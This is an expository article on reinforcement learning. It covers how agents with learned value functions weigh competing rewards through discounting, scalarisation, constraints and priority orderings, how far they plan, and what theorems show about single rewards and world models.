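# Trade-offs and planning in AI agents with learned values

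## Rewards, values, models and plans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents, which are programs that act, receive a numerical reward for the result, and adjust themselves to receive more reward in future. An agent's environment is everything it acts on, such as a chessboard or a factory floor. Much of the mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's work on sequences of decisions in the 1950s. The field's best-known products are game-playing programs, including Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which reached roughly grandmaster level at backgammon, and AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest Go players in 2016. Developers now apply the same methods to robots and language models.

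Many of these agents learn a score for situations and actions, equal to the benefits they can expect minus the penalties. Such an agent makes trade-offs if it gives up some of one good for more of another at a sensible rate, and it plans if it works out a course of action before taking it. It is easy to misjudge whether an agent can do either, or how far ahead it can plan, because a learned score already includes many trade-offs and can produce far-sighted behaviour without planning.

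### A robot with a battery

The usual formal description of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), the actions available in each state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state and reward for every state and action. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A single frame of a video game therefore usually doesn't qualify as a state, since it shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

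A robot that collects empty cans in an office has a battery that is either full or low. With a full battery the robot searches, which brings in 2 cans per step on average; 70% of the time the battery stays full, and otherwise it drops to low. With a low battery the robot can either return to the charger, which takes one step and brings in nothing, or keep searching. If it keeps searching and the battery lasts, it collects the usual 2 cans on average and the battery stays low. If the battery dies, someone has to carry the robot to the charger, and the reward for that step is −3. The reward therefore already weighs benefits against drawbacks, and the designer has chosen the weights so that one rescue cancels out three cans.

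The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually counted for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts. If rewards are bounded, any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite even if the rewards never stop. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

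A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action, or its action probabilities, in each state. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ after that. In practice the agent has only learned estimates of these functions, and people use the same names for the estimates. Reward and value can differ, since a step that brings no reward may have a high value because of where it leads.

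Values at neighbouring moments hang together in a way that nearly all the methods in this field exploit. Everything after the first reward is itself a return, one that starts a step later, so $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma V^\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\right]$$

In words: the value of a state equals the reward to expect on the next step plus the discount factor times the value to expect of the state that follows. A version for the best possible policy replaces the average over the policy's actions with a maximum. For optimal action values, which carry a star, it reads:

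$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(S_{t+1},a') \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

For the robot, this is simple enough to solve by hand. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot always recharges when the battery is low, then $V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{full})$ and $V(\text{full}) = 2 + 0.9\,[0.7\,V(\text{full}) + 0.3\,V(\text{low})]$, which gives about 15.7 for a full battery and 14.2 for a low one. If the robot searches on a low battery instead, and the battery lasts through the search 70% of the time, the expected reward on the next step is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 3 = 0.5$, compared with zero for recharging. But the action value of searching, which includes the later consequences, is about 13.7, compared with 14.2 for recharging, so recharging is the better choice.

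The better choice also depends on the chance of the battery lasting and the penalty for a rescue. With a penalty of 3, searching on a low battery becomes the better choice once the chance of the battery lasting passes about 84%. This break-even point rises to about 94% if the designer raises the penalty to 10, and falls to 63% if the penalty is 1. Cans are weighed against rescues in the arithmetic that combines both into one return, not in a separate module.

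### Learning a value from experience

Solving the equations by hand required the probabilities, and an agent usually doesn't have them. Temporal-difference learning does without. After each step the agent takes the reward it has just received, adds the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and moves its estimate for the state it left part of the way towards that sum:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\right]$$

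The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the robot's current estimates are 10 for a full battery and 12 for a low one, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. It searches with a full battery, finds 2 cans, and the battery drops to low. The target is $2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12.8$, so the error is $12.8 - 10 = 2.8$. Adding a tenth of the error to the old estimate gives a new estimate of 10.28.

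That moves the estimate toward the true value, which is about 15.7. But the target included a guess, the estimate for a low battery. If that guess had been 8 instead of 12, the target would have been 9.2, and the same lucky search would have lowered the estimate to 9.92. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The estimates provably converge to the true values if the agent stores them in a table with one entry per state, follows a fixed policy, keeps visiting every state, and uses step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. That guarantee does not hold in general for neural networks, which most modern agents use instead of tables.

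Bootstrapping also combines experience from separate episodes, which an observer could easily mistake for reasoning about consequences. Imagine eight short episodes with no discounting. In one, the agent starts in state A, moves to state B for no reward, and finishes with nothing. In the other seven it starts in B, and six of those end with a reward of 1. An agent that averages the returns it has seen after A gives A a value of 0. Temporal-difference learning, repeated over the same eight episodes until the estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because A leads to B and six of the eight visits to B ended with a reward of 1. It reaches this value even though no episode ran from A to a reward and the agent never looked ahead from A.

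### Five points soon or ten points later

If an agent must choose between 5 points after 2 steps and 10 points after 8 steps, with nothing else to gain or lose, the options have values $5\gamma^2$ and $10\gamma^8$.

| Discount factor | 5 points after 2 steps | 10 points after 8 steps | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.61 | 2.72 | 5 points |
| 0.90 | 4.05 | 4.30 | 10 points |
| 0.95 | 4.51 | 6.63 | 10 points |

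The values are equal when $\gamma^6 = 0.5$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.89. The agent takes the 5 points if its discount factor is lower and waits if it is higher.

If the discount factor stays at 0.9 and the amount varies, the late reward has to be about 9.41 points to match 5 points after 2 steps, so the agent turns down 9 and accepts 10. The late reward has to be about 11% larger for each further step of delay. Learned values therefore trade size against delay from the start, at a rate the designer sets by choosing the discount factor.

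If both rewards move 100 steps further away, the ratio between the two values stays the same, so an agent with exact values still waits for the 10 points. But at a discount factor of 0.9, the gap between the options shrinks from a quarter of a point to less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. An agent whose estimates are off by even a small amount can no longer tell which is better. How such errors grow or shrink with the horizon is a question for theory, but the example shows that a perfectly consistent preference can be unusable when rewards are far away.

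### Acting well with and without lookahead

An agent that passes up 5 points and walks eight steps for 10 looks far-sighted. Quite different computations could lie behind the same walk.

Looking up the answer takes the least computation. The agent stores action values and takes the action with the largest value in the current state. This is called the greedy choice, and with exact optimal action values it is optimal, even though the word suggests short-sightedness. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, so the largest of these values in $s$ is the best return that any policy can expect from there. The same holds in the next state and at every later step. The can robot with a low battery compares 14.2 with 13.7 and heads for the charger. It gives up half a point now for the sake of later cans, but it only has to compare two stored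 numbers, because later rewards were already taken into account when it learned them.

An agent may also store a policy directly and skip even the comparison. If it stores only the values of states, it also needs a way to predict which state each action leads to, so it must look one step ahead.

Good long-term behaviour alone doesn't prove that an agent is planning. If its learned values are right, it can act perfectly over any horizon by looking them up.

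An agent's stored action values are rarely exact. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, far too many to solve the Bellman equation for every one, so a real agent relies on an approximation that makes mistakes. Search can correct some of them, but it requires a model, which is anything that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. When choosing an action, the agent uses the model to simulate several sequences of actions. It adds up the predicted rewards along each sequence, adds its value estimate for the final state, and takes the first action of the best sequence. Usually it then discards the results and searches again from the next state. Tesauro found that TD-Gammon chose better moves when it searched deeper, but took longer over each one. Search helps to the extent that the model is more reliable than the stored action values. If those values were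 exact, searching with a perfect model would not change the agent's choices.

The third possibility is to use the model during training but not when choosing actions. Dyna, an early design of this kind, adds simulated steps between real ones. In each simulated step, the agent picks a state and action it remembers, uses the model to predict the outcome, and applies the same update it would apply to real experience. In a small maze of 47 squares, an agent with no simulated steps took about 25 runs to find a near-optimal route. With 5 simulated steps for every real one it took about 5 runs, and with 50 it took about 3. After that, all the agents follow roughly the same route by looking up stored values, so an observer couldn't tell from the route alone which of them had trained on simulated steps.

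Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call search at the moment of choice "decision-time planning" and imagined practice "background planning". They count both as planning because both use a model, learned or given, to construct imagined futures. They say decision-time planning often handles uncertainty well and adapts quickly to new situations, but may not be enough when rewards are rare or the game is highly strategic. Background planning, they add, often needs less real experience, but the stored policy it produces is as brittle as any other in situations unlike its training. Many agents, including DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero, combine the two.

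Both kinds of planning also depend on the accuracy of the model. In another version of the maze, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps while the old path stayed open. The basic Dyna agent never switched, because its model didn't contain the shortcut. More imagined practice only reinforced the old route and gave the agent no reason to explore. A variant that received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time did find the new path.

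### Tests for a trade-off and for a plan

Since the same behaviour can have such different origins, both terms need a strict sense.

An agent makes a trade-off if its choices shift systematically, and at a consistent rate, with the amounts on offer. A robot that recharges whenever its battery is low, however many cans are in front of it and however likely the battery is to last, fails this test. It follows a priority rule, which may be a good rule. An agent also fails if it demands 9.4 points for waiting when the early option is listed first and 7 points when it is listed second, because its rate depends on the order of the options. The rate can vary with the amounts (the tenth can may be worth less than the first), but the same amounts should give the same rate however someone presents them. Rates should also combine consistently. If an agent treats one rescue as equal to three cans, and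 one can as equal to two minutes of work, it should treat a rescue as equal to about six minutes, at least where the amounts are small enough for the rates to hold steady.

This is a test of behaviour, and an agent can pass it by looking up stored values. An agent with accurate values and a single numerical reward passes almost automatically, and its success mostly reflects what the designer put into the reward. We learn more from a pass when nobody specified the agent's exchange rates.

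An agent is planning only if a representation of future steps causes its present choice. Success on a long task isn't enough to show this, for the reason just given. Finding information about future moves inside the agent isn't enough either, because a network could carry it as a by-product: the features of a position that determine the current move also make later moves predictable. To test for causation, a researcher has to change the imagined future and see whether the present action changes to match. This is straightforward with a search program, since the researcher can switch the search off or give it a false model. With a neural network, the researcher has to find the relevant internal activity and alter it. If a language model writes out a plan, the researcher can edit the plan and check whether the actions follow the edit. This check is needed because a model could write a sensible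 plan and then act as it would have acted anyway.

A weaker test uses only the agent's behaviour. The experimenter closes a corridor far ahead, lets the agent see that it is closed, and watches whether the agent changes course at once. An agent with a table of values for the old maze will keep going until new experience corrects the table, while one that searches with an up-to-date model will turn round immediately. A quick change of course is evidence for planning but not proof, because a network trained on thousands of mazes with different walls may have learned a direct link from "wall over there" to "go left here", with no lookahead.

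The causal test defines planning more narrowly than Hamrick and colleagues do. By this test, the Dyna agent planned while it trained but no longer plans when it walks the maze. Some researchers would object that this is too strict, since the imagined practice shaped how the agent walks the maze. The test is strict because stored results of past planning can fail when circumstances change in ways the practice never covered, whereas an agent that plans when it chooses at least has a chance to notice the change.

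Both tests apply to two different groups of agents. Game and robot agents often have explicit value functions, so a researcher can read out the numbers and compare them with what the agent does. Language models fit the framework more loosely. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats much of their later training as reinforcement learning. The reward may come from a second model that has learned from people's comparisons of answers, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. The policy is then the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. But a finished language model normally produces text without a value estimate. If it scores outcomes by their benefits and drawbacks at all, it does so implicitly, and researchers have to infer the scores from its choices or its internal activity.

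## What theory proves about trade-offs in a single learned value

The can-collecting robot weighed rescues against cans because its designer had made one rescue worth as much reward as three cans. A designer can combine any number of goods into one reward in the same way. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how engineers usually do this for a water reservoir. They assign a large penalty to a flood, a reward to power output and a penalty to every step in which farmers go short of water. They train an agent, watch what it does, and change the numbers until they find the behaviour acceptable. This procedure cannot produce some trade-offs, whatever numbers the engineers try. An example with two goods and three policies shows why.

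### One price for each good

Suppose the agent receives a separate reward for each objective, so that every policy has a list of expected returns instead of a single one. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. To choose between them, the agent needs a scalarisation, which is a rule $u$ that turns the list into one number. The simplest kind is linear:

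$$u(\mathbf{V}^\pi) = w_1V_1^\pi + w_2V_2^\pi + \cdots + w_nV_n^\pi$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the ratio between two of them is an exchange rate. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a point on the first objective is worth three on the second, however much of either the agent already has. Linear rules are also convenient because a weighted sum of returns equals the return from a weighted sum of rewards. The designer can apply the weights at every step to give the agent a single ordinary reward, so the Bellman equation and temporal-difference learning work as before.

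Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no linear weighting picks the third policy. A rule that maximises the lower of the two objective scores does pick it, because the policies' lower scores are 0, 0 and 4.

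The third policy loses because it lies below the straight line between the two extremes, in a dent in the front. If it scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line and win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

The same numbers show why engineers find weights hard to tune. Raising $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 swaps one extreme for the other, but raising it further to 0.99 changes nothing, so no setting gives an engineer a bit more balance. Hayes and colleagues similarly point out that in power production, doubling the reward for output doesn't generally double the output.

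### Averages and single runs

One could reply that (4, 4) is a poor policy, because an agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between the two extremes averages (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. More generally, if the agent may choose between policies at random, then for any policy on the front, some mixture of the policies that linear weights can find does at least as well on average.

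But every single run under the coin toss ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so one objective always gets nothing. Whether that matters depends on where the rule $u$ goes. The designer can apply it to the average outcome, $u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$, or apply it to each outcome and then average, $\mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$, where $\mathbf{G}$ is the list of returns from one run. If each of the three policies scores the same on every run, the rule that looks at the worse objective gives:

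| Policy | Utility of the average | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Either extreme | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 4) every time | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the extremes | 5 | 0 |

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and only the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. Similarly, a patient who will have only one treatment needs that treatment to go well, whatever the average result. With a linear rule, the two calculations always agree, so designers don't have to choose between them.

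Average utility also makes learning harder. For example, an agent that wants to maximize the smaller of two totals might enter a last room where it can pick up 3 units of either good. It should take the second good if it has already collected (5, 0), and the first if it has collected (0, 5). A table of action values with one entry per room and action can't be right in both cases, because the room is the same. The Bellman equation fails here because the utility of a whole run is no longer the sum of the utilities of its parts. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard repair, which is to add the rewards received so far to the state. The agent then has many more states to learn about.

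### A comparison on two small tasks

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested how much of a Pareto front agents find in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). In Deep Sea Treasure, an agent steers a submarine, loses a point for every step, and can pick up more valuable treasure further away. The version used in the paper has ten optimal solutions on a front that is concave throughout.

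Shah and Jeewa compared three methods, each with ten random seeds and 400,000 training steps. The first learned a separate action value for each objective and combined them with linear weights. The second used Chebyshev scalarisation, which is related to the worse-objective rule. It measures how far each objective falls short of an ideal value, multiplies each gap by a weight, and picks the action whose largest weighted gap is smallest. They trained both methods with 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1. The third method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights and learns many optimal policies in a single training run.

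| Method | Solutions found, of 10 | Hypervolume (true front 801.84) | Distance from true front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |

Agents with linear weights found only the nearest and furthest treasures. With discounting, these score (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64) on treasure and time. The two tie when the weight on treasure is about 0.30, and the linear agent jumps from one to the other at that point, as it did between (10, 0) and (0, 10). This failure is hard to see in the hypervolume, a common measure of the area that a set of solutions covers, because two of the ten solutions reach 97% of the true figure.

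The result for linear weights follows from the geometry, so it mostly confirms the theory. The Chebyshev result is more informative, because that rule can find solutions in dents and was given more weightings than there were solutions. Shah and Jeewa observed that both scalarised methods found some solutions during training and then lost them. A likely reason is the problem described above, since the agent applied a non-linear rule to action values that contained no record of past rewards.

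The order reversed on the second task, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shape. With 64 weightings each, linear weights ended with 12 solutions and Chebyshev with 9, according to the results table (the paper's text gives 14 and 11). Four-Room has too many states for Pareto Q-learning, which stores its values in a table, so the paper's evidence for that method comes from one small task with a known answer.

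### Limits, and the price of tightening them

A designer may not know what a rescue is worth in cans, but may know how many rescues are tolerable. The task is then to maximise the expected return $V_r$ while the expected cost $V_c$ stays at or below a limit $d$. The usual method adds a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\left[V_c(\pi) - d\right]$$

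The agent adjusts its policy to raise $L$, while the training program raises $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is linear scalarisation again, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate, so one unit of cost offsets $\lambda$ points of reward.

Suppose a cautious policy earns 10 at no cost, a bold one earns 16 at a cost of 4, and the limit is an average cost of 2. Leaving out the term $\lambda d$, which both share, the cautious policy scores 10 and the bold one scores $16 - 4\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is below 1.5, the agent is bold and exceeds the limit, so training raises $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the agent is cautious and training lowers it. This pushes $\lambda$ towards 1.5, a value the designer did not set. Within the limit, the agent does best by being bold half the time, for an average reward of 13. Relaxing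 the limit from 2 to 3 would let it be bold three quarters of the time and earn 14.5, so one more unit of permitted cost adds 1.5 to the reward, which equals $\lambda$. With a limit of 4 or more, the constraint no longer matters and $\lambda$ falls to zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that if some policy stays strictly inside the limits, the best value of the constrained problem equals the value of the problem with the right multiplier. In the example, both are 13. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) extends the result to agents that don't randomise, for a class of problems with continuous states and actions.

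Even with the right rate, the agent may not know which policy to follow. At $\lambda = 1.5$, the cautious policy, the bold policy and every mixture of them score the same, even though the bold policy breaks the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) addresses problems of this kind, in which no weighted combination of the rewards leads to the optimal policy. It makes the multiplier $\lambda$ part of the state, so the agent can switch between bold and cautious behaviour as $\lambda$ rises and falls, and its average cost can settle at the limit.

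An average limit has the same weakness as the coin toss, since individual runs can go far over it. Newer methods therefore require safety in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single multiplier doesn't suit this requirement, because it penalizes danger equally in every state. A continuous range of states would in theory need infinitely many multipliers, and the paper proposes replacing the single multiplier with a multiplier network.

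### Priorities without a price

Some designers don't want an exchange rate between safety and cans. Under a strict priority ordering, or lexicographic ordering, the agent compares options on safety first and on the number of cans only if safety is tied, so no number of cans makes up for any extra risk.

A very large weight on safety can imitate this if there are only a few options. Suppose any two options that differ in risk differ by at least one percentage point, and at most 100 cans are at stake. The designer then gets the same order by counting an accident that is sure to happen as a loss of more than 10,000 cans. But if differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, a single extra can outweighs a small enough difference, however large the weight on safety.

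In practice, an agent with a strict ordering would hardly ever consider the number of cans, because two learned estimates of risk almost never tie exactly. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes the common compromise, in which the agent optimises one objective while the others meet set thresholds, sometimes with a little slack. Until it meets the thresholds, such an agent still follows a priority rule and makes no trade-off.

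### Who sets the exchange rate

| Method | Who or what sets the rate | When |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | The engineer | Before training |
| Limit with a multiplier | The training process, given the engineer's limit | During training |
| Strict priority | Nobody, because there is no rate | |
| Weights as an input to the policy | The user | At each use |
| Learning a set of policies | The user, by picking a policy | After training |

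Hayes and colleagues object to the first row on both political and technical grounds. An engineer who fixes the weights for a reservoir must guess both a government's preferences and how the agent will respond to the weights. Multi-policy methods let the people responsible see the available outcomes before they choose one.

A policy can also take the weights as an input, along with the state. Vamplew and colleagues describe a network that does this for action values and uses what the agent experiences under one weighting to update its values for the others, which saves much training. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) studied such policies in simulated robots, one of which has to balance speed against energy use. They ran that robot with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.75 and 0.25. Long leaps make it faster but use more energy than short strides. The user can change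 the rate without retraining, but a policy that has learned from linear weights still cannot reach (4, 4).

Sometimes even the users don't know the rate. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a mining company that could risk breaking its delivery contracts in order to explore. A hard constraint may be too strict, because management might accept a breach for a large enough find. A penalty equal to the contractual fine leaves out the damage to the company's reputation, which nobody can quantify. So the agent learns one policy for each of several possible penalties, and management chooses after seeing what each policy does.

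Reward weights are also hard to choose because they depend on the units. A vacuuming robot may earn reward for square feet cleaned and lose it for kilowatt-hours used, and a weight that looks moderate in one unit can be enormous in another. Abdolmaleki and colleagues avoid weights on rewards. In their method, the designer limits how far each objective can shift the policy's action probabilities in one update, and these limits stay the same if the unit of energy changes. The method found every Pareto-optimal policy on a standard benchmark, but the designer can't read off from the limits how much cleaning a kilowatt-hour is worth.

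### Is one reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, went further and proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise reward. They accept that agents have several objectives, but argue that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also argue that a solution to the general problem will solve special cases such as multi-objective learning.

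Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this reverses the general and special cases. A single reward is a list of length one, so a method for lists covers single rewards but not the reverse. They argue that linear weights miss the dents in a front, that no single number can represent a strict priority ordering, and that an agent which has only ever seen a total has no information about the separate rewards to use when its priorities change. They also appeal to biology. Some brain regions may represent different kinds of value on a common scale, but the weights shift, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal.

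The biological argument seems the weakest of these, because if hunger is part of the state, a single reward can give food a higher value when the animal is hungry. Whether the others hold depends on the kind of preferences one has in mind, and this question has an exact answer.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved that preferences over what happens to an agent fit a single reward if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

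- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads to one that pays a banana on heads, if both coins pay chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
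- Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the gap between them by that step's discount factor and changes nothing else.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility $u$ for whole histories whose expected value the agent should maximise. The fifth allows that utility to break up into rewards that depend only on the latest step $t$, followed by the rest of the history $h$:

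$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The discount factor may differ from step to step, which lets the theorem cover tasks with an end as well as endless ones.

Most of the methods above break one of these conditions. The worse-objective rule, applied to averages, ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0). Mixing each half and half with (0, 10) gives averages of (2, 7) and (5, 5), which reverses the ranking and so violates independence. A limit on average cost also violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. With a limit of 2, the cautious policy that earns 10 beats the bold one that earns 16 at a cost of 4. When each is mixed half and half with doing nothing, the bold policy wins, because it earns 8 at a cost of 2, which is within the limit, while the cautious one earns only 5. A strict priority ordering violates continuity, because even a tiny chance of the riskier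 outcome makes a gamble worse than any safe option.

The worse-objective rule, applied to single runs, satisfies the first four conditions and fails only the fifth. Three units of the second good are worth 0 to an agent that starts with nothing and stops after collecting them, but they are worth 3 after a step that brought 5 units of the first good. No discount factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 3. Bowling and colleagues point out that a single reward still exists in such cases if it may depend on the whole history. At each step, the agent receives the increase in utility. In the room with two goods, an agent that holds (5, 0) would get 3 points for picking up the second good and none for the first. A single reward is therefore enough here, provided the agent keeps track of its totals.

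Attitudes to risk can work the same way. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and loses points for variance in its total. If it loses more than 2 points per unit of variance, it does best to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. To do that, it must remember the first reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also shows how much depends on the state. It keeps the environment and its states fixed and considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each kind, it identifies tasks that no reward that depends only on the latest step can express. In one, the agent has two actions in each of two states, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two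 states.

If the agent visits both states whatever it does, the value of a policy is one number for its choice in the first state plus another for its choice in the second. The two acceptable policies together contain the same choices as the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have the same total value, and the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. Adding the first action to the state solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or shows that none exists.

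A list of rewards can express more than a single reward can. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, including this one, there is a list of rewards that singles it out. Bowling and colleagues reply that this requires breaking at least one of the five conditions. Independence and continuity are hard to insist on if they rule out an ordinary safety limit, though someone who thinks rationality requires all five conditions will see breaking one as a defect in the preferences.

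Completeness is open to a different objection, which is that some values may not be comparable. Having no way to compare justice with mercy is different from being indifferent between an apple and a banana. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that describing goals by a single reward rules out values that can't be compared or lack a common measure.

Even when a suitable single reward exists, it may not help much in explaining why an agent did something. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that breaks a vase. If the robot uses a single value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. A robot with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight.

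## What theory proves about planning over long horizons

Even with a well-chosen reward, an agent may fail at tasks that take many steps. Mathematical results address what an agent has to know about its environment to succeed, and how much its mistakes can reduce its performance as the horizon grows.

### What success at many goals requires

With one fixed reward, the can-collecting robot could act perfectly by comparing stored action values, without storing probabilities. An agent that accepts new goals needs more than values learned for a single reward. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at goals with many steps, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from its policy.

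The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either complete every step of a repair or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

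The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best agent would reach a goal 80% of the time, this one must reach it at least 72% of the time. If that holds for all goals up to a depth $n$ greater than 1, the observer's estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

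When the can robot searches with a full battery, the battery has a 30% chance of dropping to low. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at a goal depth of 101, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 7 percentage points. Making the estimate ten times as precise requires goals about a hundred times as deep. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must encode the probability to within 7 points if it maintains that rate up to depth 901. However, the guarantee doesn't ensure that an agent accounts for rare events. If an event has a probability of 1%, the first agent's error can reach 1.5 points, so it may act as if the event never happened.

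The observer estimates each probability by setting either-or goals and watching the agent's first move. Suppose the robot also has a left and a right button. It can succeed by pressing left and then searching with a full battery 100 times, with the battery dropping at most $k$ times. Or it can press right and make the same searches, with the battery dropping more than $k$ times. A capable robot presses right if $k$ is 10 and left if $k$ is 50. The better choice changes at 30, so the observer can infer that the battery has a 30% chance of dropping in each search. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly near 30, where both routes are about equally likely to succeed, so the estimate is only approximate.

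Myopic agents, which pursue only goals due on the next step, don't need such knowledge. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all these goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so its choices can't reveal that value.

They also tried the extraction on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents on random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and at every depth the agents failed completely at some goals. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth, as long as the average failure rate was low. Nayebi (2026) has since proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate on the either-or goals is enough, even for agents that randomise.

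### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that randomise and to agents that see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. This is because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, but no world model can be recovered from its choices.

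The same paper shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot succeeds if the battery either drops on the first search or lasts through the first three. If each search has a 30% chance of causing a drop, lasting through three is more likely, at 34%, so a perfect agent aims for that. If the battery has to last through four searches instead, the chance falls to 24%, so the agent aims for the drop. An observer who sees a perfect agent make both choices can conclude that the chance of a drop is between 28% and 32%.

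The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can reach without noticing. There is also no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make its 100 searches, so only the first choice, between left and right, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result may fail once speed matters.

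The goals in the proof test whether the agent knows how often something happens but hardly test whether it can plan a route, which weakens the theorem as evidence about planning.

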